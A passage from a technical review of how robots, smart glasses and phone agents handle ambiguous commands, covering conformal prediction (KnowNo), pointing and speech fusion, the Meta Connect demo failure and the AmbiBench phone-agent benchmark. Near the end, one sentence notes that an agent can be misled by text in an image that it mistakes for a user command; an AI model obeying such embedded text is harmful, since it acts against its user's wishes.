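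2. The model has to choose one letter, and the software reads off the probability it gives to each.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option or stops the robot.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, whatever they mean.

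The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide which options to keep, so that the right one is among them in a chosen share of cases. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because if the model is often confidently wrong in the known cases, the threshold drops and the robot asks more often.

Ren and colleagues used 400 such cases, called the calibration set, and labelled the right option in each. Every case gets a score:

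κ = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right option

With N cases and a permitted failure rate ε, the cutoff q̂ is the

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N

quantile of the scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. Put more simply, q̂ is the kth lowest score, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are only nine cases, in which the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores then run from 0.05 to 0.90. For a success rate of 80%, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. For 90%, k = 9 and the threshold falls to 0.10. Here is what the robot would do in three new scenes, again with invented probabilities:

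| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Likeliest other option | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Takes plastic bowl | Asks |
| 0.93 | Not present | 0.04 | Takes plastic bowl | Takes plastic bowl |

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the options it keeps will include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, averaged over many commands and possible calibration sets. Since any one calibration set could be unrepresentative, Ren and colleagues calibrate a little more strictly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the set they have.

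The 85% average includes commands about which the robot asked, so its success rate when it acts alone could be lower. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, the robot reached the right plan in 87% of cases and asked in 67%. If all the failures had occurred in the 33% of cases where it didn't ask, 39% of the decisions it made alone would have been wrong. The true share is probably lower, because some failures occur when the robot asks but the right option isn't on its list.

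The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the calibration cases. If those were four hundred examples from an office kitchen, it doesn't cover a home with different dishes. Tasks with several steps are harder, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still considers the assumption of similar cases less plausible for sequences.

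Sometimes the model fails to propose the right action. Option E lets the person name the missing action if it stays on the list, but if it falls below the threshold, the robot may carry out a wrong option without asking. Such failures count toward ε, so they stay within the limit only if the model overlooks the right action about as often in use as it did during calibration.

The scene description must also be correct. If the object detector misses one of the bowls, nothing in the language model's input shows that the command is ambiguous. This is a serious weakness, given that Qwen3-VL detected only a third of the duplicate objects in the JAG-D test. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot can carry out its plan and that people answer its questions correctly.

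### How often the robot succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, Simple Set, which adds options in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation. They then tested the methods on a robot arm sorting toy food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

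| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the robot asked them in most trials. Many of those questions were necessary because the researchers had withheld some of the person's preferences in the food test. In the kitchen, the robot failed some tasks even with the right plan, and no question about the plan could have prevented those failures.

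KnowNo also met its target with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the options, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time. The guarantee can therefore hold even with a poor model, but the user has to answer more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tuned language models to leave fewer options on the list, which reduced the number of requests for help.

### Robots that guess

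Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of choosing from a written list. The model turns camera images and a command into movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most leading models of this kind build on a pretrained vision-language model. They can't necessarily ask questions, though. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), a model trained in the usual way outputs movements for every input, even if the command is empty or garbled.

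One possible explanation is the training data. In three of the four parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, each scene has only one task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on camera images alone, and it completed 86% to 99.6% of the tasks in those parts, nearly as many as a model that also received commands. In the fourth part, where one scene allows several tasks, it completed only 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model that received commands. A model can therefore do well in much of its training while paying little attention to commands.

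*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model π0.5, when told not to do a task, did it in 29 of 30 runs. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of command from the internal state of the models studied with over 99% accuracy. This information had little influence on the robot's movements. If there were two bowls on the counter, a robot running such a model would probably take whichever one its training examples favoured.

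### Reading doubt from camera images

Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, added a check before the robot moves. A planner shortens the command to a goal such as "grasp red block", and an object detector lists the objects in view. The system then divides its attention among these objects, with weights α that add up to 1. The entropy of the weights shows how evenly it has divided them:

H = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ

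If one bowl gets 0.95 and the other 0.05, H is about 0.20. If each gets 0.5, H is 0.69. When H is too high, the robot signals that it needs clarification.

In simulation, the standard model OpenVLA asked for clarification on 9% of ambiguous commands and carried out 74% of clear ones. ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% and carried out 89%. A needless question counts as a failure, so ProGAL-VLA asked one for at most 11% of the clear commands. It did much better than the vision-language models in the previous section that asked about nearly everything.

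However, the detector still has to find both bowls, and the test covers only objects that share features such as type or colour. The test also ends when the robot signals for clarification, so the robot never gets an answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), another robot benchmark, puts clarifying questions and refusals in the same category, so its scores can't show whether a robot asked anything useful.

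Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, tested their system on a real robot arm, including whether it completed the task. They trained a small vision-language model on 1,150 artificial dialogues about images from the robot's cameras. The model labels a command as ambiguous or clear and asks questions until it can state exactly what the person wants. A separate model then controls the arm. If the requested object isn't there, the robot refuses.

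Using Ask-to-Clarify, the robot received ambiguous commands for 11 tasks, such as pouring water from one of three cups, and completed 82.7% of 220 trials. Choosing targets at random would have been right about 36% of the time. The vision-language-action model π0, which can't ask questions, received clear commands and completed 79.1%. The difference is only eight trials, so it doesn't show that Ask-to-Clarify is better at the tasks themselves. The robot did about equally well when it received clear commands, so its questions made up for almost everything missing from the ambiguous ones.

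When Lin, Zhu and colleagues continued to train the dialogue model while teaching the robot to move, the model lost its ability to ask questions and the robot failed every trial. They therefore left the model unchanged during this second stage. The dialogues were based on images from the same recordings that taught the robot its movements, so the robot might be worse at noticing ambiguity in an unfamiliar kitchen.

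In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) applied conformal prediction to movements. Their system, UPS, generates ten possible movements and predicts what the cameras would show after each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, and the descriptions and "none of the above" become the options. If only one movement remains after conformal prediction narrows the options, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, a person guides the arm, and the robot learns from the correction. UPS can therefore detect when the robot can't carry out a command it has understood, which KnowNo doesn't check.

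The ten movements may all be alike even when the command is ambiguous. If someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and every movement leads to the right-hand hole, that hole looks certain to be the correct one. UPS therefore has the model first consider what the person might mean, including that they might be left-handed. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked poorly and in some cases led the robot to ask a question almost every time.

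Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real arm that placed a cup in one of two bins. An earlier method that used a vision-language model without calibration improved success by 45 percentage points for clear commands but only 15 for ambiguous ones. UPS's questions added another 15 points for ambiguous commands, or three of 20 trials, although the paper's introduction gives the improvement as 30%. With UPS, a person had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% for a method that requests help when several copies of the robot's policy disagree. That comparison counts a whole question as one step, which makes talking to the user look like very little work. The robot's policy was smaller than a vision-language-action model and trained for these tasks, though Yuan and colleagues say UPS would work with vision-language-action models.

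### When the mistake is physical

A kitchen fire can't be undone, unlike a wrong order, which the user can often cancel. Under the expected-cost rule from the first section, the robot should therefore ask at a much lower level of doubt before using the microwave than before moving a toy donut. KnowNo doesn't make this distinction, because every failure counts equally toward ε.

A developer could set a smaller ε for dangerous actions, but would need more calibration cases. Since k can't be larger than N, N must be at least 1/ε − 1. A 5% failure rate requires 19 cases, and KnowNo's 400 cases allow a rate as low as about 0.25%. A limit of one failure in 100,000 would require 99,999 cases. Ren and colleagues took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 99,999 at that pace would take about 375 hours. With fewer cases than the minimum, the robot would have to keep every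 option and ask every time. For the metal bowl, forbidding the robot from putting metal in a microwave is far easier.

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep unsafe actions to at most 5% of those the robot carries out, a measure closer to what a kitchen owner cares about. They trained a predictor to recognise when a robot was about to use too much force, and had the robot decline those actions. In simulation, the unsafe share fell from 8.6% to 3.1%, while the robot declined to act on about a fifth of its decisions. But the 5% limit held in only 86% of repeated tests using different splits of the data.

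Singh and colleagues also tested a shortcut: generating several movements and treating disagreement among them as doubt. Their software produced the different movements by adding random noise to a single one. The disagreement closely tracked the amount of noise, with a correlation of 0.98, and had almost no relation to unsafe force. Variation that came from the model itself was somewhat more informative.

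A robot can sometimes resolve its uncertainty by using another sensor instead of asking a person. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied robots that had to work out why a task had failed. For some failures, force data identified the cause with a score of 0.99, while no image-based method scored above 0.55. Given images, six vision-language models did no better than they would have by always naming the most common cause, and their stated confidence did not indicate when they were right. Asking a person one question raised their accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.81. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and costs.

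The timing of a question also matters more for a robot than for an agent that fills in forms. A robot that becomes unsure halfway through pouring hot soup can't simply freeze until someone answers. It should ask which bowl to use before it lifts the pot, and it can safely clear counter space while it waits.

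## Smart glasses that combine speech, pointing and camera

In September 2025, Meta demonstrated its smart glasses live at its Connect conference. The cook Jack Mancuso wore a pair running Live AI, a feature that follows what the wearer sees and says, so he didn't have to repeat a wake word. When he asked for help with a steak sauce, the glasses twice responded incorrectly that he had already combined the base ingredients.

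### What went wrong on stage

Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference* has a transcript of the exchange:

1. Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI." After four seconds, the assistant complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients.
2. He asked for a Korean-inspired sauce. The assistant began to list soy sauce and sesame oil, and he cut in with "What do I do first?"
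3. Five seconds passed without a reply, so he asked again.
4. The assistant said that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear.
5. He asked a third time and got almost the same answer.

Mancuso and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both blamed the Wi-Fi, as Lutz reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* (2025). But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later said that the venue's loudspeakers had broadcast Mancuso's command, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. He said Meta had sent the building's Live AI traffic to a development server to protect the demonstration, and the glasses overwhelmed it. According to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*, this hadn't happened in rehearsal because fewer people were wearing the glasses.

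An overloaded server could explain the long pauses, but UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* notes that Bosworth didn't explain the false statement about the ingredients. It suggests that the server may have returned stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. Another possibility is that the assistant treated its unfinished list as a completed step, because Mancuso interrupted when it had just named two ingredients. Without Meta's logs, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

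The first mistake resembles the one in Portland, where an Echo woke up because something sounded like "Alexa". This time the phrase was correct, but Mancuso said it, not the people wearing the glasses. UploadVR notes that Alexa, Google and Siri could restrict sensitive commands to a recognised voice, while Meta AI had no such feature. That restriction would have kept the audience's glasses from responding to Mancuso.

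The camera didn't prevent the false answer either, although it should have shown whether the ingredients were in one bowl. Mancuso's repeated question was another sign that something was wrong. Mercury, the flight-booking system from two decades earlier, treated a repeated city name as such a sign. Live AI could have responded to the third "What do I do first?" by asking what he had done so far.

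### What "this" refers to

Combining speech with pointing is much older than smart glasses. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a room at MIT where the user sat in front of a wall-sized screen with a position sensor on one wrist. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of at most 120 words and accepted up to five per sentence. The user could point at the screen and say "Create a blue square there" to add a shape, or "Put that there" to move one.

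The program placed the new square wherever the user was pointing when they said "there". If the user paused before "there", the program waited to read the position of the hand. "Put that there" needs two such readings, one for the shape and one for its destination.

Bolt's users could see what the program had registered. A small white cross showed where they were pointing, and a shape briefly lost some of its colour when they selected it. The system could also ask aloud about ambiguous input, according to *Put-that-there*, a later description of the project by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen. They assumed from the start that speech recognition would never be completely accurate.

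Identifying what a user is pointing at is harder for smart glasses than it was for Bolt's program, which drew every shape itself and had a record of where each one was. Glasses must find objects in a camera image. The camera follows the wearer's head, so it can miss something that the wearer sees from the corner of an eye, and the pointing hand can cover a small object. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) created *WearVQA*, a benchmark for questions about pictures from wearable devices, because earlier benchmarks used high-quality images that didn't show the wearer's view.

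Many glasses also lack anything like Bolt's white cross. At the 2025 conference, Meta announced a model with a built-in display for $799 and a standard one without a display for $379. Someone wearing the cheaper pair can't see which object the agent has selected, so the agent has to name it aloud.

Timing is also harder. Suppose a wearer says "put this next to that" and moves a finger from a mug to a bottle within a second. If the agent captures the image a second late, it will see the finger pointing at the bottle and may think "this" means the bottle.

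### How one channel can correct another

Speech and pointing can each correct errors in the other, which researchers call mutual disambiguation. Oviatt's 1999 paper *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture* examined this with over 2,000 commands from native and accented speakers of English. According to her later article *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, combining channels is especially useful when the speaker has an accent or the surroundings are noisy.

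To combine speech and pointing, the agent needs several possible readings of each, with a score for every reading. In an invented example, a wearer points at a crowded shelf and says "that jug". The speech recogniser scores "mug" slightly higher than "jug", and the pointing software scores the box next to the jug slightly higher than the jug itself. The agent multiplies the two scores for each object, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%.

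| Object | Speech | Pointing | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 10% |
| Jug | 40% | 40% | 0.160 | 67% |
| Box | 10% | 55% | 0.055 | 23% |

The agent picks the jug even though neither channel ranked it first. If the recogniser had passed on only the word "mug", the agent could not have found the jug. A cascade that sends a plain transcript to the text model therefore loses much of the benefit of a camera.

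Multiplying the scores assumes that the channels make mistakes independently and that their percentages are about right. If the pointing software reports 55% confidence but is right only a third of the time, pointing has too much influence on the result.

### Recovering missing words from a picture

A picture might also supply a word that the microphone missed. Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze tested this in *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions* (2019), using spoken descriptions of photographs. They trained speech recognisers with and without access to the pictures, then replaced colour words and some nouns in the test recordings with silence.

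On undamaged recordings, the word error rate was 25.1% without pictures and 20.9% with the best method of adding them. But when a colour word was missing from the recording, no model with pictures could supply it if the ordinary recogniser had failed to. Replacing the correct picture with a random one raised the error rate by only about half a percentage point. The models had apparently benefited from pictures during training without learning to use them to fill in missing words.

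A year later, the same researchers got a different result in *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020). They removed words from the training recordings as well, so that the picture could help the model during training, and used a simpler collection of 40,000 spoken captions. When silence replaced common nouns, the model recovered 57.8% of them with the right picture, compared with 46.0% from sound alone. With white noise instead of silence, the figures were 57.3% and 43.3%.

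The model without pictures did so well because the captions were predictable. A language model that chose among the masked words, using only the surrounding text, was right 45% of the time. Commands such as "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" are much less predictable, and the camera can't capture the house number unless it is visible, for instance on a label.

Wrong pictures lowered the recovery of nouns by more than right ones raised it. The drop was 43.5% relative to the recogniser without pictures, which works out at about 26% of the nouns recovered. A model that has learned to rely on the camera therefore does worse than one without a camera when the picture is wrong.

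Even the right picture can introduce an error. One caption described a boy holding a basketball, with the key nouns removed. The ordinary recogniser wrote "boy" and "soccer ball". The one that also used pictures got "basketball" right but wrote "man" instead of "boy".

Newer models take in speech and images together, but they still often miss visual clues that people use easily. An agent that uses a picture to fill in a word it didn't hear is guessing what the user said. If a car horn drowns out the word after "pass me the" and the agent sees one jug on the table, it would do better to ask "The jug?" than to act as if it had heard the word.

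### Asking about words, pictures and gestures

*Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes software for AI glasses that checks for three kinds of problem before the agent answers. The software works with existing models without extra training. In the paper's main example, a wearer points at something in a shop and asks, "Is this a good gift?"

The first module fills in information missing from the user's words. A language model lists the information it has and what it still needs, such as the recipient, the occasion and the budget. It ranks the missing items by importance, asks the user about the most important one, and adds the answer to the conversation. It repeats this until nothing important is missing, then summarizes the request.

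The second module checks the picture. If the wearer asks about a menu, a vision-language model extracts the word "menu" and an object detector looks for one. The software then checks whether the menu is too small, too large or cut off, and measures blur from the sharpness of edges and the amount of fine detail. If it finds a problem, it gives an instruction such as "Move further away" or "Hold steady". If it can't find a menu, it asks the wearer to point the camera at it.

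The third module works out what the wearer is pointing at. From a single image, it estimates how far away everything is and finds the base and tip of the finger in three dimensions. The direction of the finger is

v = (tip − base) / |tip − base|

The software follows this direction until it meets a surface. Suppose the base of the finger is at (0, 0, 40) and the tip at (3, 0, 44), in centimetres, with the last number giving the distance from the camera. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has a length of 5, so v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). At 100 cm from the base of the finger, the line reaches (60, 0, 120). If the camera image shows a surface 120 cm away at that point, the wearer is probably pointing at it.

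Small errors grow with distance. If the software places the fingertip half a centimetre too far to the right, the line lands at 70 cm instead of 60, where the next mug may be. The method is also less reliable for thin or reflective objects, because errors in the estimated distance can make the line pass through them.

The software then crops the picture to include both the target and the hand, and gives the crop to the vision-language model along with the question. In Yang and colleagues' tests, cropping worked better than marking the target in the full picture, which lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 points. Other objects in the full picture probably interfered with the model's answers.

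### What the gain of 30% means

The paper's summary reports a gain of about 30%, which means percentage points. This gain was measured on text alone, using the CLAMBER benchmark, where language models had to judge whether a request was vague.

| Model | One prompt | With Clarifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 54.2% | 65.4% |
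| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 54.9% | 60.1% |

The small models improved a lot, but from a very low start. If they only had to choose between "vague" and "clear", and the test contained about as many of each, random guessing would have scored 50%. A score of 24% suggests that the models had trouble following the long prompt. In another test, one small model gave no usable answers with a single prompt. The Clarifier may therefore have helped partly by giving small models simpler instructions. That is useful on glasses with little computing power, but it doesn't show that the models became good at recognising vague requests.

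The improvement can also take a lot of the user's time. On a second benchmark, a small Mistral model recovered none of the missing details with one prompt and 74.8% with the Clarifier, but it needed an average of 12 rounds of conversation. Few people would answer that many questions about a gift while in a shop. GPT-4 went from 75.4% to 80.5%, and its conversations grew from 1.85 rounds to 3.71. Under the cost rule from the first section, five more points do not justify two more questions unless the missing detail matters.

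Yang and colleagues tested the other two modules on 1,000 samples recorded with AI glasses. Half were flawed pictures, for which the software had to give the right correction. GPT-4o did so in 40.6% of cases on its own and 61.4% with the Clarifier, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 46.2% to 64.6%. According to the paper's summary, the module raised accuracy by over 20%, but only GPT-4o gained that much, while the other seven models gained 12 to 18 points. These gains are larger and more convincing than those for pointing, since a program can measure whether a menu touches the left edge of the picture.

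The other half of the samples tested pointing. With the Clarifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers rose from 67.4% to 72.6%, and the eight models gained between 3 and 7 points. The best model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. All these samples contained pointing gestures, so the test doesn't measure how often the software would mistake another movement, such as reaching for a cup, for pointing.

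It also leaves out the timing problem that Bolt's program had to solve. Each sample is a still picture that already shows the gesture, whereas an agent watching live video has to choose the frame that matches the word "this". On a powerful desktop graphics card, the software took less than 0.4 seconds to find the pointing direction, but the language model took another 5.7 seconds. By then the wearer's view may have changed, so the agent should store the picture from the moment of the gesture.

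### Side conversations around the wearer

People wear glasses while they talk to others, so the agent also has to tell which words are meant for it. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,842 recordings made with AI glasses in places such as cafés, cars, parks and construction sites. Speakers followed scripts loosely to sound natural. In one task the model had to turn a request into a tool call, and in another it had to stay silent during side conversations.

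| System | Correct tool call | Side conversations and real requests told apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.9% | 66.0% |
| Whisper and GPT-5 (cascade) | 35.7% | 73.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 68.1% | 91.4% |
| Meta's model, one audio track | 58.5% | 85.4% |
| Meta's model, two audio tracks | 63.9% | 93.9% |

The last column covers 582 side conversations and 500 real requests. A model that always responded would score 46%, so Kimi-Audio, at 47%, appears to have responded to nearly everything. GPT-4o scored low on tool calls because it sometimes answered the wearer directly instead of calling a tool.

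The comparison between Meta's two models is the best evidence here that an extra channel can help. Glasses have several microphones, and software normally blends their signals into one track that favours the wearer's voice, which removes most of the information about where each sound came from. The second model received the signal from one microphone as well as the blended track, and the error rate for side conversations fell from 14.6% to 6.1%. This is probably because the wearer's mouth, unlike a bystander's, is always in the same place relative to the glasses.

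With construction noise 15 metres away, the second model scored 70.1% across the tasks, compared with 58.9% for the first. In a quiet office, both scored 68.4%. The extra track therefore helped when there was noise to separate from the wearer's voice. It should help less when the wearer turns to a friend and says "remind me to call Anna", because the voice and its position are the same as in a command. Lin, Xu and colleagues suggest adding head direction and camera images.

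Reasoning also helped Gemini but delayed its responses. The average wait for a first response rose from 1.6 to 5.5 seconds, mostly because of searches and translation. For tool calls, the wait rose only from 1.4 to 2.1 seconds, which seems acceptable before sending a message or changing a calendar.

Meta's researchers both ran this test and built the two models. The other systems date from 2025 or earlier. *WearVox* includes no camera images, so it can't show whether a model understands what "this" refers to. Ivry and colleagues add that the test checks the tool calls a model proposes but not whether they complete the task. A newer collection, *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), has 106 hours of four-channel conversation recordings, but it tests how well models transcribe and understand conversations, not how they respond to commands.

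### When another channel adds errors

More input makes a command clearer only if it comes from the same moment and describes the same thing. If the wearer who wanted the jug has already lowered their hand when the agent takes its picture, the finger may happen to point straight at the box, while the speech scores stay the same.

| Object | Speech | Late pointing | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
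| Mug | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 19% |
| Jug | 40% | 5% | 0.020 | 15% |
| Box | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 67% |

The agent is now as confident about the box as it was about the jug, so a rule such as "ask below 60%" would not catch the mistake. But the products add up to only 0.135, down from 0.24, because the two channels agree less. An agent could ask when this total is low. It would have to keep the separate scores until it decides whether to ask, and a developer would have to set the limit using test cases.

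A clear command can also fail because of bad timing. Later in Meta's demonstration, Zuckerberg tried four times, without success, to answer a video call on his glasses with a wristband that reads hand gestures. Bosworth said the display had gone to sleep just as the call arrived, which triggered a bug that blocked this call and the ones after it. Meta had never seen the bug in its tests, and better gesture recognition wouldn't have helped.

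Input channels can also fail at the same time. When a wearer turns to answer a friend, the jug leaves the camera's view as the microphones pick up words not meant for the agent. In Mancuso's kitchen, speech and images depended on the same overloaded server.

Another input channel can still help after a misunderstanding. *Error resolution during multimodal human-computer interaction* (Oviatt and VanGent, 1996) describes an experiment with deliberately generated recognition errors, in which people switched to another way of giving input, or to other words, when the system misunderstood them. An agent can make this switch easier. If it has misheard "jug" twice because of a noisy fan, it can ask the wearer to touch the object, since the noise won't interfere with that answer.

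Glasses can also use information that the wearer hasn't put into a command. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) tests whether models can infer a wearer's goal from video, sound, and records such as calendars and search histories. If the wearer is shopping for a gift, the agent might infer from a birthday in the calendar who the gift is for. But if the wearer is buying for somebody else that day, the calendar entry would mislead the agent just as a wrong picture would, so the agent should name the person whose birthday it found before it recommends or orders anything.

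## Incomplete orders to phone, car and desktop assistants

Someone who tells a phone agent to "order a hamburger meal" hasn't said which burger or drink they want, so the agent can read every word correctly and still order the wrong meal. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents that operate phone apps handle such orders. AutoGLM, a model built to operate phone apps, completed 65.2% of the tasks when the order spelled out every step, and none when the order was as vague as the hamburger order. The agents received all orders as text, so mishearing could not have affected the results.

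### Four ways to order the same lunch

*AmbiBench* has 240 tasks in 25 Android apps. Sun and colleagues first decided what the user wanted, then wrote instructions that stated less and less of it. In their main example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

| Level | What the order contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every wish and the path through the app | Open the app, go to the menu, search for the meal, pick the drink, pick "No Ice" under "Customize", pay |
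| Standard | Every wish, but no path | A Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | Only the main item | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
| Ambiguous | Only a general aim | "Order a hamburger meal" |

When a meal order is incomplete, the agent discovers part of what is missing when it reaches a screen with a choice of drinks. The ice setting is easier to overlook because it has a default and sits in a submenu. If the order is ambiguous, the agent has to find out which meal the user wants before it can plan anything.

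GPT-5 plays the user and answers the agent's questions about missing details. If the order was complete, or the agent asks whether to press a button, GPT-5 tells the agent to decide for itself.

In this test, whenever an order leaves out a detail, the user wants something other than the app's default. If the app preselects Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. An agent therefore can't pass by accepting whatever the app suggests. This makes the test good at showing whether an agent found out what the user wanted, but also harsher than everyday life, where many customers are happy with the default. AutoGLM's score of zero doesn't mean it would get every vague order wrong on a real phone.

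### A weaker agent that can ask

AutoGLM ran in its official software, which gave it no way to ask the user questions. Sun and colleagues write that it showed "zero willingness to interact", but their table lists it as unable to interact. Its fall to zero shows what happens to a capable agent that can't ask, but not whether the model would have asked if it could.

The table gives averages over all four levels. The last column shows how much of the missing information each agent obtained through questions.

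| Agent | Can ask | Wishes met | Tasks fully completed | Missing details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy with Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 48.7% | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM | No | 48.3% | 35.4% | – |
| Fairy with UI-TARS | Yes | 31.6% | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS | Yes | 24.6% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 | No | 33.8% | 20.4% | – |
| AppAgent | No | 27.9% | 10.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 17.6% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

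Fairy uses GPT-4o to plan and a second model to carry out the plan. It was worse than AutoGLM at following detailed orders, but with Gemini 3 Flash it completed 26.2% of the tasks whose orders were incomplete and did better overall.

Sun and colleagues then reran the incomplete orders that Fairy had fulfilled, this time with questions switched off, and Fairy completed none of them. When only successes are rerun, some will usually fail by chance, but chance wouldn't make all of them fail. The rule about defaults probably explains the result, because Fairy had no way to learn about the Coke Zero without asking.

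Qwen3-VL could ask questions but rarely did, and even the better version of Fairy obtained less than a fifth of the missing details. A language model also rated the questions. It marked a question down if the agent was asking about something it already knew or should decide alone, asking "which one?" without naming the options, or requesting permission for a click. On average, 87% of UI-TARS's questions were acceptable by this standard, compared with 74% of those from the better version of Fairy, which obtained more of the missing details.

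All these agents use older or fairly small models, so their scores are a weak guide to the best phone agents of late 2026.

### How partial scores hide the failure

The "wishes met" column gives credit for every detail an agent gets right. This can make guessing look as good as asking. Suppose three customers each have three wishes:

| Agent | First order | Second order | Third order | Wishes met | Orders fully right |
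|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 0% |
| Asks, then fails once | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 67% |

The guessing agent gets something wrong for all three customers, while the other agent satisfies two of them. The real results show a smaller gap of this kind between AutoGLM and the better version of Fairy. They met almost the same share of wishes, but Fairy completed five percentage points more tasks. At the two vague levels, some agents completed no tasks but still had high partial scores, because they could guess some of the details from typical orders.

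Scoring an agent on how many steps it gets right has the same weakness. An agent that opens the app, finds the meal and pays has taken most of the right steps, even if it chose the wrong drink. It gets credit for paying, even though the user has now paid for the wrong drink.

Partial scores still help developers see how far an agent got, but the share of fully completed tasks is a better measure of whether customers received what they wanted. A language model also did this scoring, and it agreed closely with three human experts on 100 recorded runs.

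### When the agent misreads the screen

An agent can also fail even when the order is complete, because it misreads the screen. It may confuse two similar icons or press the plus sign in the wrong row of a shopping basket. It may also act on an outdated view and tap where a button was before a banner loaded and pushed it down. Asking the user a question beforehand wouldn't prevent these errors, since the order was clear.

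The detailed orders in *AmbiBench* leave nothing out, so they are the best place to look for misreadings of the screen. Fairy still carried out only 66.7% of the key steps in them, compared with 81.3% for AutoGLM. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way Fairy perceives the screen. Its software marks the buttons and fields so that the model can pick a mark instead of working out a position in the picture. It places the marks using a description of the layout in code, which is unreliable for many commercial apps. If the description omits a button, the button gets no mark, and Fairy may be unable to select it even though it is visible. This diagnosis comes from the recorded runs, so poor planning may also account for some of the gap.

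Even with detailed orders, 44.5% of AutoGLM's actions were redundant, a category that includes correcting wrong clicks, going back and repeating steps. Part of its high success rate came from trial and error. This does little harm while an agent is browsing a menu, but a wrong tap on a payment page may cost the user money.

Desktop agents also misread screens, which is probably one reason the agents in Chiba and colleagues' tests of dictated tasks often failed even with typed instructions. Text in an image can also mislead an agent if the model mistakes a sentence on a sign or web page for a command from its user.

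An agent that shows users the basket before paying gives them a chance to catch both kinds of mistake, the plus sign in the wrong row and the Coke that should have been a Coke Zero. McDonald's Archy does something similar at the drive-through. Users are less likely to catch mistakes in details the basket doesn't display, which may well include the ice.

### Looking it up or asking the driver

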